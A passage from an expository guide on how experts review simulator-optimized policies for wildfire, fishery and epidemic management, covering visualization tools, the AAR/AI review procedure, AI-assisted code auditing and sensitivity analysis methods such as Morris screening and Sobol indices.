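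The effect on timber is also unsettled. Houtman and colleagues estimated a large timber loss from letting fires burn, but harvests changed little in the repaired simulator and rose in the 2017 study. These results don't directly contradict one another, because the studies measured somewhat different things, but a reviewer should still ask for separate charts of harvests, tree growth and firefighting costs under both policies. The developers could also repeat the comparison with the permitted harvest held fixed. If letting fires burn then lost its advantage, that advantage would depend on the harvest rule, and managers should not expect it on land with different rules.

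### Limits of the evidence

McGregor and colleagues call their case study anecdotal. The economists were co-authors who had formulated the problem, and the doctoral student who built MDPvis worked alongside them. The economists knew what the landscape should look like and had help whenever the tool confused them, while an outside reviewer would have neither advantage. Among domain experts, the tool is intended only for those willing to spend time learning how a Markov decision process works.

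The economists found serious bugs the first time they used MDPvis, which shows that charts can reveal faults the developers had missed. But their simulator was still under development and probably had more obvious bugs than a mature one would. Nobody knew how many faults it contained, so the case study can't show how many the economists overlooked. Measuring that would require a test with faults planted in advance.

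Model exploitation is particularly hard to find this way because a reviewer can't draw the expected picture for a loophole that nobody has imagined. One of the 26 questions is whether the policy inappropriately exploits modelling choices, and for this reason the only advice given is to explore.

A reviewer can start by ranking pairs of rollouts by how far the optimized policy beats the baseline, then opening the maps for the largest gains. If a few implausible events produce most of the advantage, they will probably appear near the top. A small error that adds a little reward every year will not stand out. A missing mechanism, such as the fishery collapse in the earlier example, will not stand out either, because every rollout will show a healthy stock.

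Looking at many charts also produces false alarms. If each of 40 charts has a 5% chance of looking strange by luck, two will on average. The reviewer should check whether an odd pattern reappears in a new set of rollouts before reporting a bug. The reviewer should also record which version of the simulator produced each chart, because MDPvis doesn't track changes to the code.

### Comparing options in advance with Vismon

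With Vismon, a tool for fishery managers, scientists instead run the simulator for a grid of options, and managers then look through the results. In *Vismon*, Booshehrian, Möller and colleagues (2011) describe its use with a model of chum salmon in the Arctic-Yukon-Kuskokwim region of Alaska, where stocks fell sharply in the late 1990s.

The managers had to choose an escapement target, which is the number of salmon that should escape the nets and spawn, and a harvest rate to apply once the run had met that target. With 11 levels of each, there were 121 combinations. The scientists simulated each combination 500 times over 100 years and recorded 12 indicators for each run, such as the average commercial catch and the percentage of years with no commercial fishing, which produced 726,000 numbers. Before Vismon, the scientists had usually picked a few combinations by trial and error and worked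 mainly with averages.

In the paper's example, a manager first rules out unacceptable results. She allows the number of spawning salmon to miss its target in at most 50% of years, and the subsistence catch to fall into the lowest quarter of historical catches in at most 30%. She also requires an average commercial catch of at least 100,000 fish a year. As she moves each slider, Vismon greys out the combinations that fail. She then compares four of the rest in detail. When she requires the commercial catch to reach 100,000 in at least 75% of the simulations, many more combinations fail.

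This gives managers more control than a single optimized policy does. They can see how much catch they would lose by protecting more spawning fish, and avoid rules where a small change makes a large difference. They can also apply their own limits without expressing all their values in one reward function.

But this approach suits only very simple rules. The precautionary fishing rule has three numbers, so testing 11 levels of each would require 1,331 combinations. The wildfire decision tree has 14 thresholds, so the same test would require about 380 trillion. Vismon also reduces each simulated century to 12 summary numbers. A manager can see that catches are high, but not whether they depend on a stock recovering impossibly fast. Vismon is therefore better for weighing trade-offs than for finding bugs, and a reviewer would still need to see some full histories.

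The 2011 report did not include a full evaluation, although about forty scientists and policy makers from the Alaska Department of Fish and Game had given useful responses. Booshehrian, Moëller and colleagues (2012) report in *Vismon* that several fishery scientists had used the tool to communicate with policy makers, and that its deployment to policy makers in Alaska was planned. Scientists found it useful for explaining results, but that doesn't show that managers made better decisions with it.

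### Steering a simulation by hand

In a steering tool, users make the decisions themselves while the simulation runs, and they can go back and try something else. *Visual analytics decision support environment for epidemic modeling and response evaluation* (Afzal, Maciejewski and Ebert, 2011) presents one for epidemics. Users introduce control measures at different times and use a history of their decisions to compare the resulting infection and death rates. *A Visual Analytics Based Decision Making Environment for COVID-19 Modeling and Visualization* (Afzal, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool in which public health officials explore the spread of COVID-19 using information about each county.

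*World Lines* (Waser, Fuchs and colleagues, 2010) gives a detailed example from flood control. A levee had broken beside 19 buildings, and the user had to decide where a helicopter should drop sandbags. The obvious solution was to put heavy bags directly in the gap, but that barrier collapsed. After 59 simulation runs, the user had a plan with six barriers that protected 70% of the buildings. The user ran the most promising plans for longer and found that only two were stable. The chosen plan also held when the river flowed at other speeds.

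A reviewer could use a steering tool to test an optimized policy by stopping a rollout just before a doubtful decision and trying the alternative. This shows the effect of one decision more clearly than comparing two whole policies does. But it can also give the reviewer an unfair advantage, because after seeing a simulated flood, they can go back and place sandbags using knowledge that no real manager would have.

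People can exploit a simulator's errors too. In the levee example, the simulation treated sandbags as rigid blocks that stacked well, and the ground could not erode. Someone who tries 59 plans and keeps the best may end up with one that works only under those assumptions. Waser and colleagues acknowledge that their flood simulation was not yet accurate enough for real use. The one expert who assessed the case study thought the tool would be most useful for training and for quickly ruling out poor plans. The expert seems to have been Günther Blöschl, a co-author, since the paper cites his work at that point.

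*An interactive simulation and visualization tool for flood analysis usable for practitioners* reports that flood practitioners make limited use of simulation results because they often need different information or don't trust the output. Its tool lets them add water or change the rainfall and see the effect in a realistic scene. Testing the model themselves may give them better grounds for trusting it, but realistic rendering doesn't make the calculated depths more accurate.

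Steering by hand is slow, so *Run Watchers* (Konev, Waser and colleagues, 2014) automates the search for plans. It does this for flood managers in Cologne, who wanted to prepare for a breach in the walls along the Rhine. When simulated water reaches a possible barrier site, the program goes back to the last moment when the site was dry and starts a new run with a barrier in place. It stops any run in which water reaches an important building. A faster mode follows only one run at a time, but it can miss a workable plan.

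The managers also wanted to know why a plan left some buildings unprotected, so the program produces a storyboard, a series of pictures that explains each decision. A picture might show, for example, that a crew would run out of time to build a barrier. A manager who knows that local crews work faster than the program assumes can challenge that step and ask for another run.

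## Running a structured review, and how many faults people find

A reviewer with maps, fan charts and storyboards still needs an order in which to examine them. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), describes a procedure that supplies one. The procedure, also called AAR/AI, is adapted from a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s for training exercises. Hospitals and fire services have also adapted the Army's method, and a meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur found that it had a moderate benefit for people.

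### The seven steps

The Army's version is a group discussion, while AAR/AI needs only a facilitator and one reviewer. They repeat steps 3 to 6 for every decision under review. The table applies the procedure to a policy's decisions about three fires in an invented fire season.

| Step | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work? | The reviewer will judge three fires from one summer of a rollout |
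| 2. Explain the objective | What does the reward function count? | Timber income minus firefighting costs |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What should happen next? | A fire starts on 20 July in very dry weather, with no storm forecast. The reviewer writes "suppress" and expects it to burn for weeks if left alone |
| 4. Identify what happened | What actually happened? | The policy let it burn, and it went out after three days |
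| 5. Examine why | Why did it happen? | The reviewer guesses that it rained, then sees the weather data. There was no rain |
| 6. Learn from this decision | Would you let the policy make this decision for you? What would you change? | Not until the developers explain why the fire went out |
| 7. Learn from the whole review | What went well, what went badly, and what should change? | Two of the three fires went out in dry weather. The reviewer asks how often this happens across all rollouts |

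The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a reviewer who first saw that the fire was small and cheap might credit the policy with a good decision. A written prediction makes it obvious that something unexpected happened. For the same reason, the reviewer guesses again in step 5 before seeing the explanation.

Dodge and colleagues tried the procedure in two small studies of students who watched an AI agent play a strategy game. Several of the 11 students in the first study were sure that the agent was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead. A forester could make the same mistake by concluding that a policy lets spring fires burn to protect the forest in August, when the policy only compares four numbers with thresholds.

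In the second study, with 22 students, one group saw a score for each action the agent had considered, and the other also saw what the agent predicted would happen after each one. The students who saw the predictions made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the other group. Those students could point to predictions that turned out wrong, while the others mostly disagreed with the agent's strategy. A reviewer should therefore ask for the predicted consequences of each decision as well as its score.

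### The 2022 experiment

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested whether the procedure helps people find more faults. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least 10 hours but had never taken a class in AI. They assigned 33 to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group by coin toss.

The participants watched a game built in StarCraft II, in which two computer players each defend two bases. In every round, the players buy buildings that produce soldiers, which then march and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying an enemy base, and if all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses. The agent under review chose its purchases using a learned model that predicted the next two rounds of the game and estimated the chance of winning.

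The replay paused at two decisions in a game the agent went on to lose. At each, participants studied a diagram of five of the 20 purchases the agent had considered (the best two, a middling one and the worst two) and their predicted results. The diagrams contained ten known faults. Five were wrong predictions of the next state, such as a damaged base regaining health, which the rules don't allow. The other five were wrong estimates of who would win. All ten had occurred naturally in the agent's model, but Khanna and colleagues exaggerated nine because people in trial runs rarely noticed the originals.

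| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Recall for wrong predictions | 26% | 9% |
| Recall for wrong estimates of the winner | 21% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

Recall is the share of the ten faults that a participant found, with half the credit for marking the right place and half for describing the fault correctly. Precision is the participant's total credit divided by the number of reports they made. It somewhat understates accuracy, because repeated reports of one fault earned no extra credit and real faults outside the list of ten earned none.

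Khanna and colleagues write that participants using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an average odds ratio of 5.9. The odds of finding a fault are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it. If 50% of one group and 20% of another find a fault, the odds ratio is 4, although the first group is only 2.5 times as likely to find it. The AAR/AI group's recall, the share of faults it found, was about three times the comparison group's.

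That is a large improvement, but the AAR/AI group still missed more than three quarters of the faults. Faults in a real simulator may also be harder to see, because all but one of the faults in the study were exaggerated. The exception was a single missing soldier, which nobody in the comparison group found.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. Both groups had the same tutorial and predicted the agent's next move before seeing it, so the comparison can't measure the value of predicting first. Only the AAR/AI group had to explain why the agent acted as it did, suggest changes and finish one row of the diagram before starting another. They could also label the problems they found. They spent significantly longer on the task, which may account for some of the gain.

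With recall this low, a review needs several people working separately. If five reviewers each had an independent 23% chance of finding each fault, together they would find about 73% of the faults. The true figure would be lower because people tend to miss the same difficult faults. At the rate in the experiment, the five would also submit about 66 reports, many of them mistaken or duplicates, and the developers would have to check them all.

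### How far the game resembles a forest

The faults were in the agent's model of the game, so the participants' task was close to checking a simulator or surrogate. A forester could spot a burned stand of trees that is mature again the next spring in the same way that a participant could spot a base that regains its health.

The experiment provides no evidence that AAR/AI helps people notice errors that build up slowly. Every fault in the game was visible within two rounds and broke a rule that the participants had just learned. There is no complete set of rules for forests, and a simulator that regrows trees 10% too fast won't look wrong in any single year.

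Khanna and colleagues also chose two decisions they knew contained faults, and participants spent between 10 and 40 minutes on each. If a simulated century contained 300 fires, reviewing them all at 10 minutes each would take 50 hours, so a forest reviewer has to choose which ones to review. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021), in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, extended AAR/AI to start with whole games before moving to single decisions and their explanations. They illustrated this version with an example but did not test it experimentally. For a forest, the reviewer could choose a few rollouts first, then a season and a few fires.

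### Searching a look-ahead tree

The same research group had already searched the agent's predictions for steps that defied common sense. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), five people spent about four hours reviewing 13 games that the agent had lost. The agent probably played better than most people with some experience of the game, so its moves were hard to criticize directly. Its look-ahead tree, which shows the possible moves and their predicted results, broke each decision into steps that a person could check.

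The team soon gave up on the early rounds, where nearly every move had the same estimated chance of winning. They focused on moments just before that estimate fell sharply, and on decisions where it varied widely between moves. They found enemy soldiers that no building could have produced, and changes in one lane caused by purchases in the other. Once, the agent predicted that its base would be destroyed, which ends the game, but then predicted a chance of winning in the next round.

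All five had developed the software or designed the agent. They knew how the model worked and where its training data was sparse, so their success doesn't show that a fishery biologist could do the same. Lam and colleagues also didn't count the faults that the team missed.

After seeing a base regain its health, they wrote a short program to search six lost games for the same error, and found it just before the defeat in four of them. This step is easier for an outsider to copy. A reviewer can describe an impossible event in words, such as a tree stand ageing 20 years in one year, and ask the developers to search every rollout for it.

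Many policies, including the wildfire decision tree and the walleye networks, don't look ahead this way, so the reviewer has to check the simulator's histories instead.

### Explanations and unwarranted confidence

Developers may offer an explanation of a policy instead of such checks, but people often can't tell whether an explanation has helped them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as losing lives as fast as possible. They asked 100 members of the public to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

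| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 35% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 29% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what influenced it | 23% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the description were little better than guessing. When they were "very confident" in one of these answers, they were right only 21% of the time. Khanna and colleagues cite an older study by Tullio and colleagues, which found that explanations corrected some misconceptions but left people's overall picture of a system largely unchanged.

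AI-written explanations can also raise confidence. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written text to explanatory charts increased people's trust in a system and their sense that they understood it. Both measures were self-ratings, so they don't show whether the extra trust was justified. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations helped people who could not solve a problem themselves, but people who knew the solution judged the AI's answer most accurately when they saw no explanation.

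Some kinds of explanation do improve decisions. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) asked people to judge an agent after an update. Participants were about equally satisfied with every set of examples, but they made the best choices about when to rely on the agent after seeing examples selected to contrast its old and new behaviour. A manager can similarly ask to see fires that the optimized policy and the current one treat differently.

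### Studies with working professionals

Few studies have tested explained policies on practitioners. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI system's. The researchers also made up four explanations of the kind that real reinforcement-learning systems provide.

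The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also stop 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the study doesn't show how many subtler errors physicians would catch.

The explanations probably contributed little. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect for the explanations. The physicians' reports of how useful an explanation was did not match how much they had looked at it. They seem to have rejected bad advice mainly because they already knew what a reasonable dose was.

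Air traffic control is a closer parallel to reviewing an optimized policy. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), professional instructors graded two computer controllers using an adapted version of the exam that human trainees take. Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon used an optimizer to plan flight paths. Each handled three half-hour simulations while an instructor watched and wrote a report.

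Falcon never let two aircraft get too close, so a score based on that outcome would have been perfect. The assessor still graded its safety unsatisfactory, because Falcon had repeatedly left aircraft where they could have come too close if a pilot had responded late or the weather had changed. Fire managers can apply the same standard and judge a decision to let a simulated fire burn as unsafe if the fire stopped short of a town only because the wind turned.

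The developers also revised Hawk in response to instructors' written comments. Its ratings went from unsatisfactory in all four areas to satisfactory in every area except safety. The retest apparently used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

Carvell and colleagues also measured how closely the instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded sessions, some by human trainees and some by machines. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they agreed about as much when grading machines as when grading people. Agreement was well above chance, but a policy's grade could still depend on who reviewed it.

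### What AI assistants add

A reviewer who can't read code can now ask an AI system to read it. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how well this works on short scientific programs, using scientists' numerical tests to determine which were faulty. After one reading, the AI auditor had flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. After eight readings, it had flagged 73% and 36%.

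Suppose a simulator has 100 functions and 10 are faulty. At these rates, the auditor would flag about 6 faulty functions and 18 correct ones after one reading, and about 7 and 32 after eight. Some of the false alarms may be justified, because the tests contain errors. False alarms rose when Dong gave the auditor the whole scientific problem instead of naming the step the code was meant to perform. It then flagged 69% of correct programs after eight readings.

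These rates will probably improve quickly. On general-purpose code, a stronger model given the same number of readings as Dong's standard auditor found 11.5 percentage points more of the faults and raised about as many false alarms.

Better models won't remove the need for a good description of the system. Three groups of auditors all missed the same 57 faults in general-purpose code, and two AI raters judged that 44 of them involved behaviour the written specification had left open. An assistant can check whether the code matches an ODD document, but if the document doesn't say how long burned pine takes to become flammable again, a forester has to supply the answer.

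Dong also tested ways to check reports of results. A simple program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports that did not match their own data, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared throughout. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The simple program raised no false alarms, so a reviewer can use both.

Assistants can also write and run tests. A property-based test states something that should always be true, such as "the burned area never exceeds the area of the map", and checks it on many generated inputs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such tests for ten widely used programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 matched bugs that others had independently reported. Of the other 136, the maintainers had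 confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet replied to the rest.

Seventy-eight percent of the tests checked properties stated in the documentation, which is another reason to ask for an ODD document. Naziri and colleagues also found that behaviour is hard to test if the program doesn't display it. For example, the shape of a fire is hard to test if the simulator reports only the total area burned each year, so the developers may first need to save more detailed output.

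Someone still has to check the reported bugs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) ran an earlier AI agent on 100 software packages and got 984 bug reports at about $5.56 each. Of the reports its authors checked by hand, 56% described real bugs and 32% were worth passing on to developers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI-assisted audit whose organizers had to withdraw a claim that a paper was wrong, because the audit had compared running times in different units.

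None of these tests involved a forest, fishery or reservoir simulator, where faults may be easier or harder to find. A reviewer who can't judge an AI's reading of the code should ask for a simulation run that demonstrates each reported fault. If the AI reports that slope doesn't affect how simulated fires spread, the developers can simulate the same fire on flat and steep ground, and a fire manager can judge the two maps of its spread.

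Experts can also write the properties themselves, without programming. For example, an expert could write that a fire should spread equally in every direction when the fuel is uniform, the ground is flat and there is no wind. An assistant can then turn that statement into a test on thousands of artificial landscapes. This test would probably have exposed the wildfire bug that the forestry economists found with MDPvis. The expert also has to decide whether a confirmed fault is large enough to change the choice of policy, and whether the reward function counts the right things.

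## Sensitivity analysis of the policy choice

A confirmed fault or a doubtful number in a simulator matters to a manager only if it could change the choice of policy. Sensitivity analysis tests for this by varying the simulator's inputs systematically and recording what changes. Developers may already have done such an analysis, but a reviewer should check which of these questions it answers:

- Which inputs change the simulated outcome, such as the total catch or the number of deaths?
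- Which inputs change the ranking of the policies?
- Which inputs change the policy that the optimizer finds when it searches again?

The answers can differ completely, even in a fishery model simple enough to solve by hand.

### A fishery with an uncertain growth rate

Suppose a fish stock of size N changes each year at the rate

rN(1 − N/K) − hN

The growth rate r is how fast the stock grows when fish are scarce, the capacity K is its size without fishing, and h is the harvest rate. The stock settles at K(1 − h/r), where growth equals catch, so the yearly yield is hK(1 − h/r). This yield is highest when h is half of r. If scientists believe r is 0.8, the best harvest rate is 0.4, which yields 0.2K.

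If r is really 0.5, that rule yields only 0.08K, while a harvest rate of 0.25 would yield 0.125K. If r is 0.35, the fleet under that rule catches fish faster than they can reproduce and eventually empties the stock. A harvest rate of 0.25 still yields about 0.07K.

The table shows each rule's regret, which is the yield it loses compared with the best rule for the true growth rate. The figures are in tonnes a year for a stock with a capacity of 10,000 tonnes.

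| True r | Best possible yield | Yield at h = 0.4 | Regret | Yield at h = 0.25 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,719 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 875 | 0 | 875 | 714 | 161 |

If the scientists are right about r, the cautious rule falls short of the best yield by 281 tonnes a year, or 14%. In the other two cases, the optimized rule falls short by more than that. A manager who wants to limit the worst regret would choose the cautious rule. One who wants the highest average yield also needs the probability of each value of r. If r can only be 0.8 or 0.5, the cautious rule has the higher average yield when the probability that r is 0.5 exceeds about 38%.

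The table compares yields after the stock has settled, so it overstates the danger if managers keep monitoring the stock. With r at 0.35 and a harvest rate of 0.4, the stock would fall from 50% to about 13% of its unfished size in ten years. Regular surveys would probably reveal the decline before the stock was gone, though the fishery might need many years to recover.

The two rules give equal yields when r equals the sum of their harvest rates, 0.65, and the cautious rule yields more whenever r is lower. The biologist therefore only needs to know whether r is above or below 0.65.

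Doubling the capacity K doubles the yield of both rules, so K affects catch forecasts but not which rule ranks higher.

The best harvest rate changes whenever r does, but the change may not matter. Any harvest rate h that leaves some fish has a regret of K(h − r/2)²/r, which grows with the square of the distance between h and the best rate, r/2. If r is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the optimizer will pick 0.375, but keeping the old rate of 0.4 loses only 0.4% of the yield. When a new search produces a different policy, a reviewer should ask how much the old policy would lose under the new assumptions.

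### Varying one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis starts from the developers' best estimates, changes one input, reruns the simulator and restores the input before changing the next. With 20 uncertain inputs, this takes 21 runs, including the original. The results are easy to interpret because each new run differs from the original in only one input.

The method cannot show what happens when several estimates are wrong together. Suppose the fishery uses the harvest rate of 0.4, and both the growth rate r and the amount of illegal fishing are uncertain. Lowering r from 0.8 to 0.55 leaves 27% of the unfished stock. Keeping r at 0.8 and adding an illegal harvest rate of 0.2 leaves 25%. Both results might look tolerable, but if both changes happen together, the total harvest rate of 0.6 exceeds the growth rate and the stock disappears. The cautious rule would leave 18% in that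 case.

This gap grows with the number of inputs. If each input can vary equally far in both directions, all the runs lie within a sphere around the best estimates. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the box of possible combinations. With ten, it fills about 0.25%, so nearly all combinations lie farther from the best estimates than any run.

Andrea Saltelli, a leading researcher on sensitivity analysis, has long criticized modellers for relying on this method for nonlinear models. *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online textbook chapter that adopts a definition by Saltelli and colleagues, makes the same objection. It attributes the method's popularity to its being easy and taking little computation, and recommends it only as a first look before a fuller analysis.

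One-at-a-time runs can still be useful to a reviewer. If a single plausible change makes the baseline beat the optimized policy, the choice is fragile. But even if no run shows this, a combination of changes that nobody tried may still reverse the choice.

### Morris screening

Morris screening, which dates from 1991, keeps the simplicity of changing one input at a time but repeats it from many starting points:

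1. Pick a random value for every input within its plausible range, and run the simulator.
2. Change one input by a fixed step, run the simulator again, and divide the change in the result by the size of the step. This ratio is called an elementary effect.
3. Keep that change and move the next input, until every input has moved once.
4. Start again from another random point, usually 4 to 10 times in all.

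For each input, the analyst then averages the absolute values of the elementary effects to measure how much the input matters overall. The standard deviation of the signed effects measures how much the input's effect varies across the input space. A large standard deviation means either that the input interacts with others or that its own effect is nonlinear, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

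In the fishery, lowering the growth rate r does a lot of harm when there is illegal fishing but little otherwise. The elementary effects of r would therefore differ greatly between starting points, which the analyst could take as a sign of a possible interaction.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure each input's share of the variation in the result. The analyst gives every input a range or probability distribution, draws many combinations and calculates

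Sᵢ = V[E(Y | xᵢ)] / V(Y)

Y is the simulated result, xᵢ is one input, E is an average and V is a variance. The numerator measures how much the result, averaged over all the other inputs, varies as xᵢ changes. If this average varies widely, the input has a large index. An index of 0.4 means that learning the input's true value would remove, on average, 40% of the variance in the result.

This first-order index leaves out interactions. The total index includes them:

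Tᵢ = 1 − V[E(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / V(Y)

The analyst can fix an input at a convenient value if its total index is near zero. A first-order index near zero doesn't justify this, because the input may still matter in combination with others.

Suppose the fishery's capacity K could be anywhere from 5,000 to 15,000 tonnes and its growth rate r anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, with all values equally likely. For the yield under the harvest rate of 0.4, K has a sensitivity index of 0.60 and r has an index of 0.37, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.03. A reviewer who saw only these figures might ask the biologists to spend their budget on measuring capacity.

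The result is very different if Y is the yield of the optimized rule minus the yield of the cautious one. The growth rate then has an index of 0.92 and capacity an index of about 0.001, with an interaction of about 0.08. The interaction arises because a larger stock increases any difference between the rules' yields, but a larger stock cannot change which rule yields more. Analysts should therefore calculate sensitivity for the difference between two policies' scores, using the same simulated weather for both.

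Even then, an input may have a high index only because it changes the size of a gain that is always positive. To find out what reverses the ranking, the analyst can group the runs by whether the optimized policy or the baseline does better, then compare the inputs in the two groups. In the fishery, the cautious rule would do better only in runs with a growth rate below 0.65, while capacity would look the same in both groups. This procedure, called regional sensitivity analysis, can reuse the runs made for the Sobol indices.

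Variance is also a poor summary when a few extreme outcomes dominate. *Sensitivity Analysis* warns that heavy-tailed results can bias Sobol indices, and wildfire damage is often heavy-tailed. Other sensitivity measures compare whole distributions of outcomes. A manager could also ask a simpler question, such as which inputs distinguish the runs where a town burns from the runs where none does.

### What the runs cost

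The table shows the computation needed to test one policy with 20 uncertain inputs, using one wildfire simulator rollout per setting and up to 7 hours per rollout.

| Method | Formula for d inputs | Runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | d + 1 | 21 | 147 hours |
| Morris screening, 10 starting points | 10(d + 1) | 210 | 1,470 hours |
| Sobol indices, 1,000 base samples | 1,000(d + 2) | 22,000 | 154,000 hours |

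Comparing two policies doubles these figures. The Sobol analysis would then take about 35 years on one computer, so most teams couldn't run it with a simulator this slow. *Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using at least 1,000 base samples and adding more until the indices stop changing.

A surrogate would be faster, but the wildfire surrogate relies on a database of results that the full simulator produced under one set of assumptions. If the developers change how soon burned pine becomes flammable again, they have to rebuild the database, which could take up to 2,520 hours for each new value. They would have to do this before every new search for a policy.

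It therefore makes sense to screen all the inputs first, study the few influential ones more closely, and rerun the policy search only for those that could reverse the policy ranking. Before attributing a new policy to a changed input, developers should also repeat the search with nothing changed, because the optimizer may return a different policy anyway.

Searching again shows how good a policy the optimizer can find when the parameters are known, as with the retrained networks in *Pretty darn good control*. To learn how well an existing policy copes when the parameters it was optimized for are wrong, experts have to test that policy itself.

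### The spread of CovidSim's predictions

CovidSim, an epidemic simulator from Imperial College London, helped move the UK government towards suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. It simulates individual people who meet at home, school, university and work. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) examined how much CovidSim's predictions depended on its inputs.

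They counted 940 input parameters, many of which had no role in simulating COVID-19, such as those for vaccination. With advice from CovidSim's developers, they tried 60 in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that seemed to matter for the main analysis. They ran the simulator 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. The standard Sobol design would have needed about 21,000 runs per scenario, but their method needed fewer because it added samples mainly for inputs that already appeared influential.

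Both scenarios combined school and university closures, social distancing, isolation of cases and household quarantine. In the stricter one, closures and social distancing began when weekly admissions to intensive care reached 60 and stopped when they fell to 15. In the other, the thresholds were 400 and 300, and the virus also spread slightly more easily.

Three inputs contributed most to the variation in total deaths: how well social distancing worked, how long people waited before isolating, and how long an infected person took to become infectious. Their individual effects together accounted for about 50% of the variance in the stricter scenario and 67% in the other. Interactions between inputs accounted for another 10% to 20%.

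For the stricter scenario, the original Imperial report predicted 8,700 deaths, and a newer version of the program gave 9,500. The average across Edeling and colleagues' runs was almost twice as high, and some unlikely combinations of inputs produced five or six times as many deaths as the original report. The relative spread of the predictions was about three times the average relative spread of the inputs in this scenario, and about twice in the looser one.

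The chosen ranges probably caused some of the increase in the average. The original report assumed that people waited one day before isolating, while Edeling and colleagues let the delay vary evenly from half a day to three and a half days, with an average of two. Other ranges worked in the opposite direction. For example, the original report assumed 50% compliance with household quarantine, while the new range was 50% to 90%. An epidemiologist can judge whether such ranges are reasonable without knowing how the program works.

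This spread is a good reason to distrust a single predicted number of deaths, but it doesn't show which intervention is best. Suppose one plan leads to between 10,000 and 50,000 deaths, depending on the inputs, and another leads to 20% more for the same inputs. Their ranges mostly overlap, yet the first plan is always better. Two plans with narrow ranges could still switch rank after a small change in one input.

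Edeling and colleagues did not set out to rank interventions, and their two scenarios can't be used to rank them because they differ both in how easily the virus spreads and in when restrictions begin. To compare plans, an analyst would have to run each one with the same 3,000 sets of inputs and count how often each did better. Changing the effectiveness of social distancing could well reverse the ranking, since it matters most to plans that rely on distancing. Changing the time before people become infectious might raise or lower deaths under every plan without affecting the ranking, but an analyst would need the paired runs to confirm this.

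The spread does matter directly when the decision involves a limit. If a plan must keep patients within the available intensive-care beds, the manager needs to know how often it would exceed them. A plan whose single prediction is just below the limit might exceed it in a large share of the runs.

### Acting a week late

Uncertainty about a policy also includes how people will carry it out. An optimizer usually assumes that they act on the right day, using correct information. Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, tested the assumption about timing. (The screening method comes from a different Morris.)

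A simple model divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Each infected person initially infects three others and stays infectious for 14 days on average. The government can restrict contact for only 28 days, and it wants to minimize the peak share of people who are infectious.

Morris and colleagues proved that the best plan first holds infections steady and then stops transmission entirely. No government could follow this plan exactly, because it would need perfect knowledge of the epidemic and would have to adjust restrictions continuously. But a fixed level of restrictions for 28 days performs almost as well. Both plans reduce the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%. If either starts a week late, the peak is only slightly lower than with no restrictions.

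Stopping all transmission for the whole 28 days is a cruder plan, but it makes the reason easy to follow. The infectious share at the start, I, becomes the first peak. After 28 days, 13.5% of those people are still infectious, and the epidemic starts to grow again. The model's equations give the height of the second peak:

second peak = 0.300 − 0.865 × I

Solving the equations for different start dates shows that waiting raises the first peak and lowers the second, because more people have recovered and can't catch the disease again. The best start date makes the two peaks equal, at 16.1%. But infections are rising quickly at that point, so a small mistake in timing changes I a lot.

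| Response | Largest share infectious at once |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 30.0% |
| Full suppression for 28 days, at the best time | 16.1% |
| The same, one week early | 23.3% |
| The same, one week late | 25.5% |
| A 25% cut in transmission throughout the epidemic | 19.5% |

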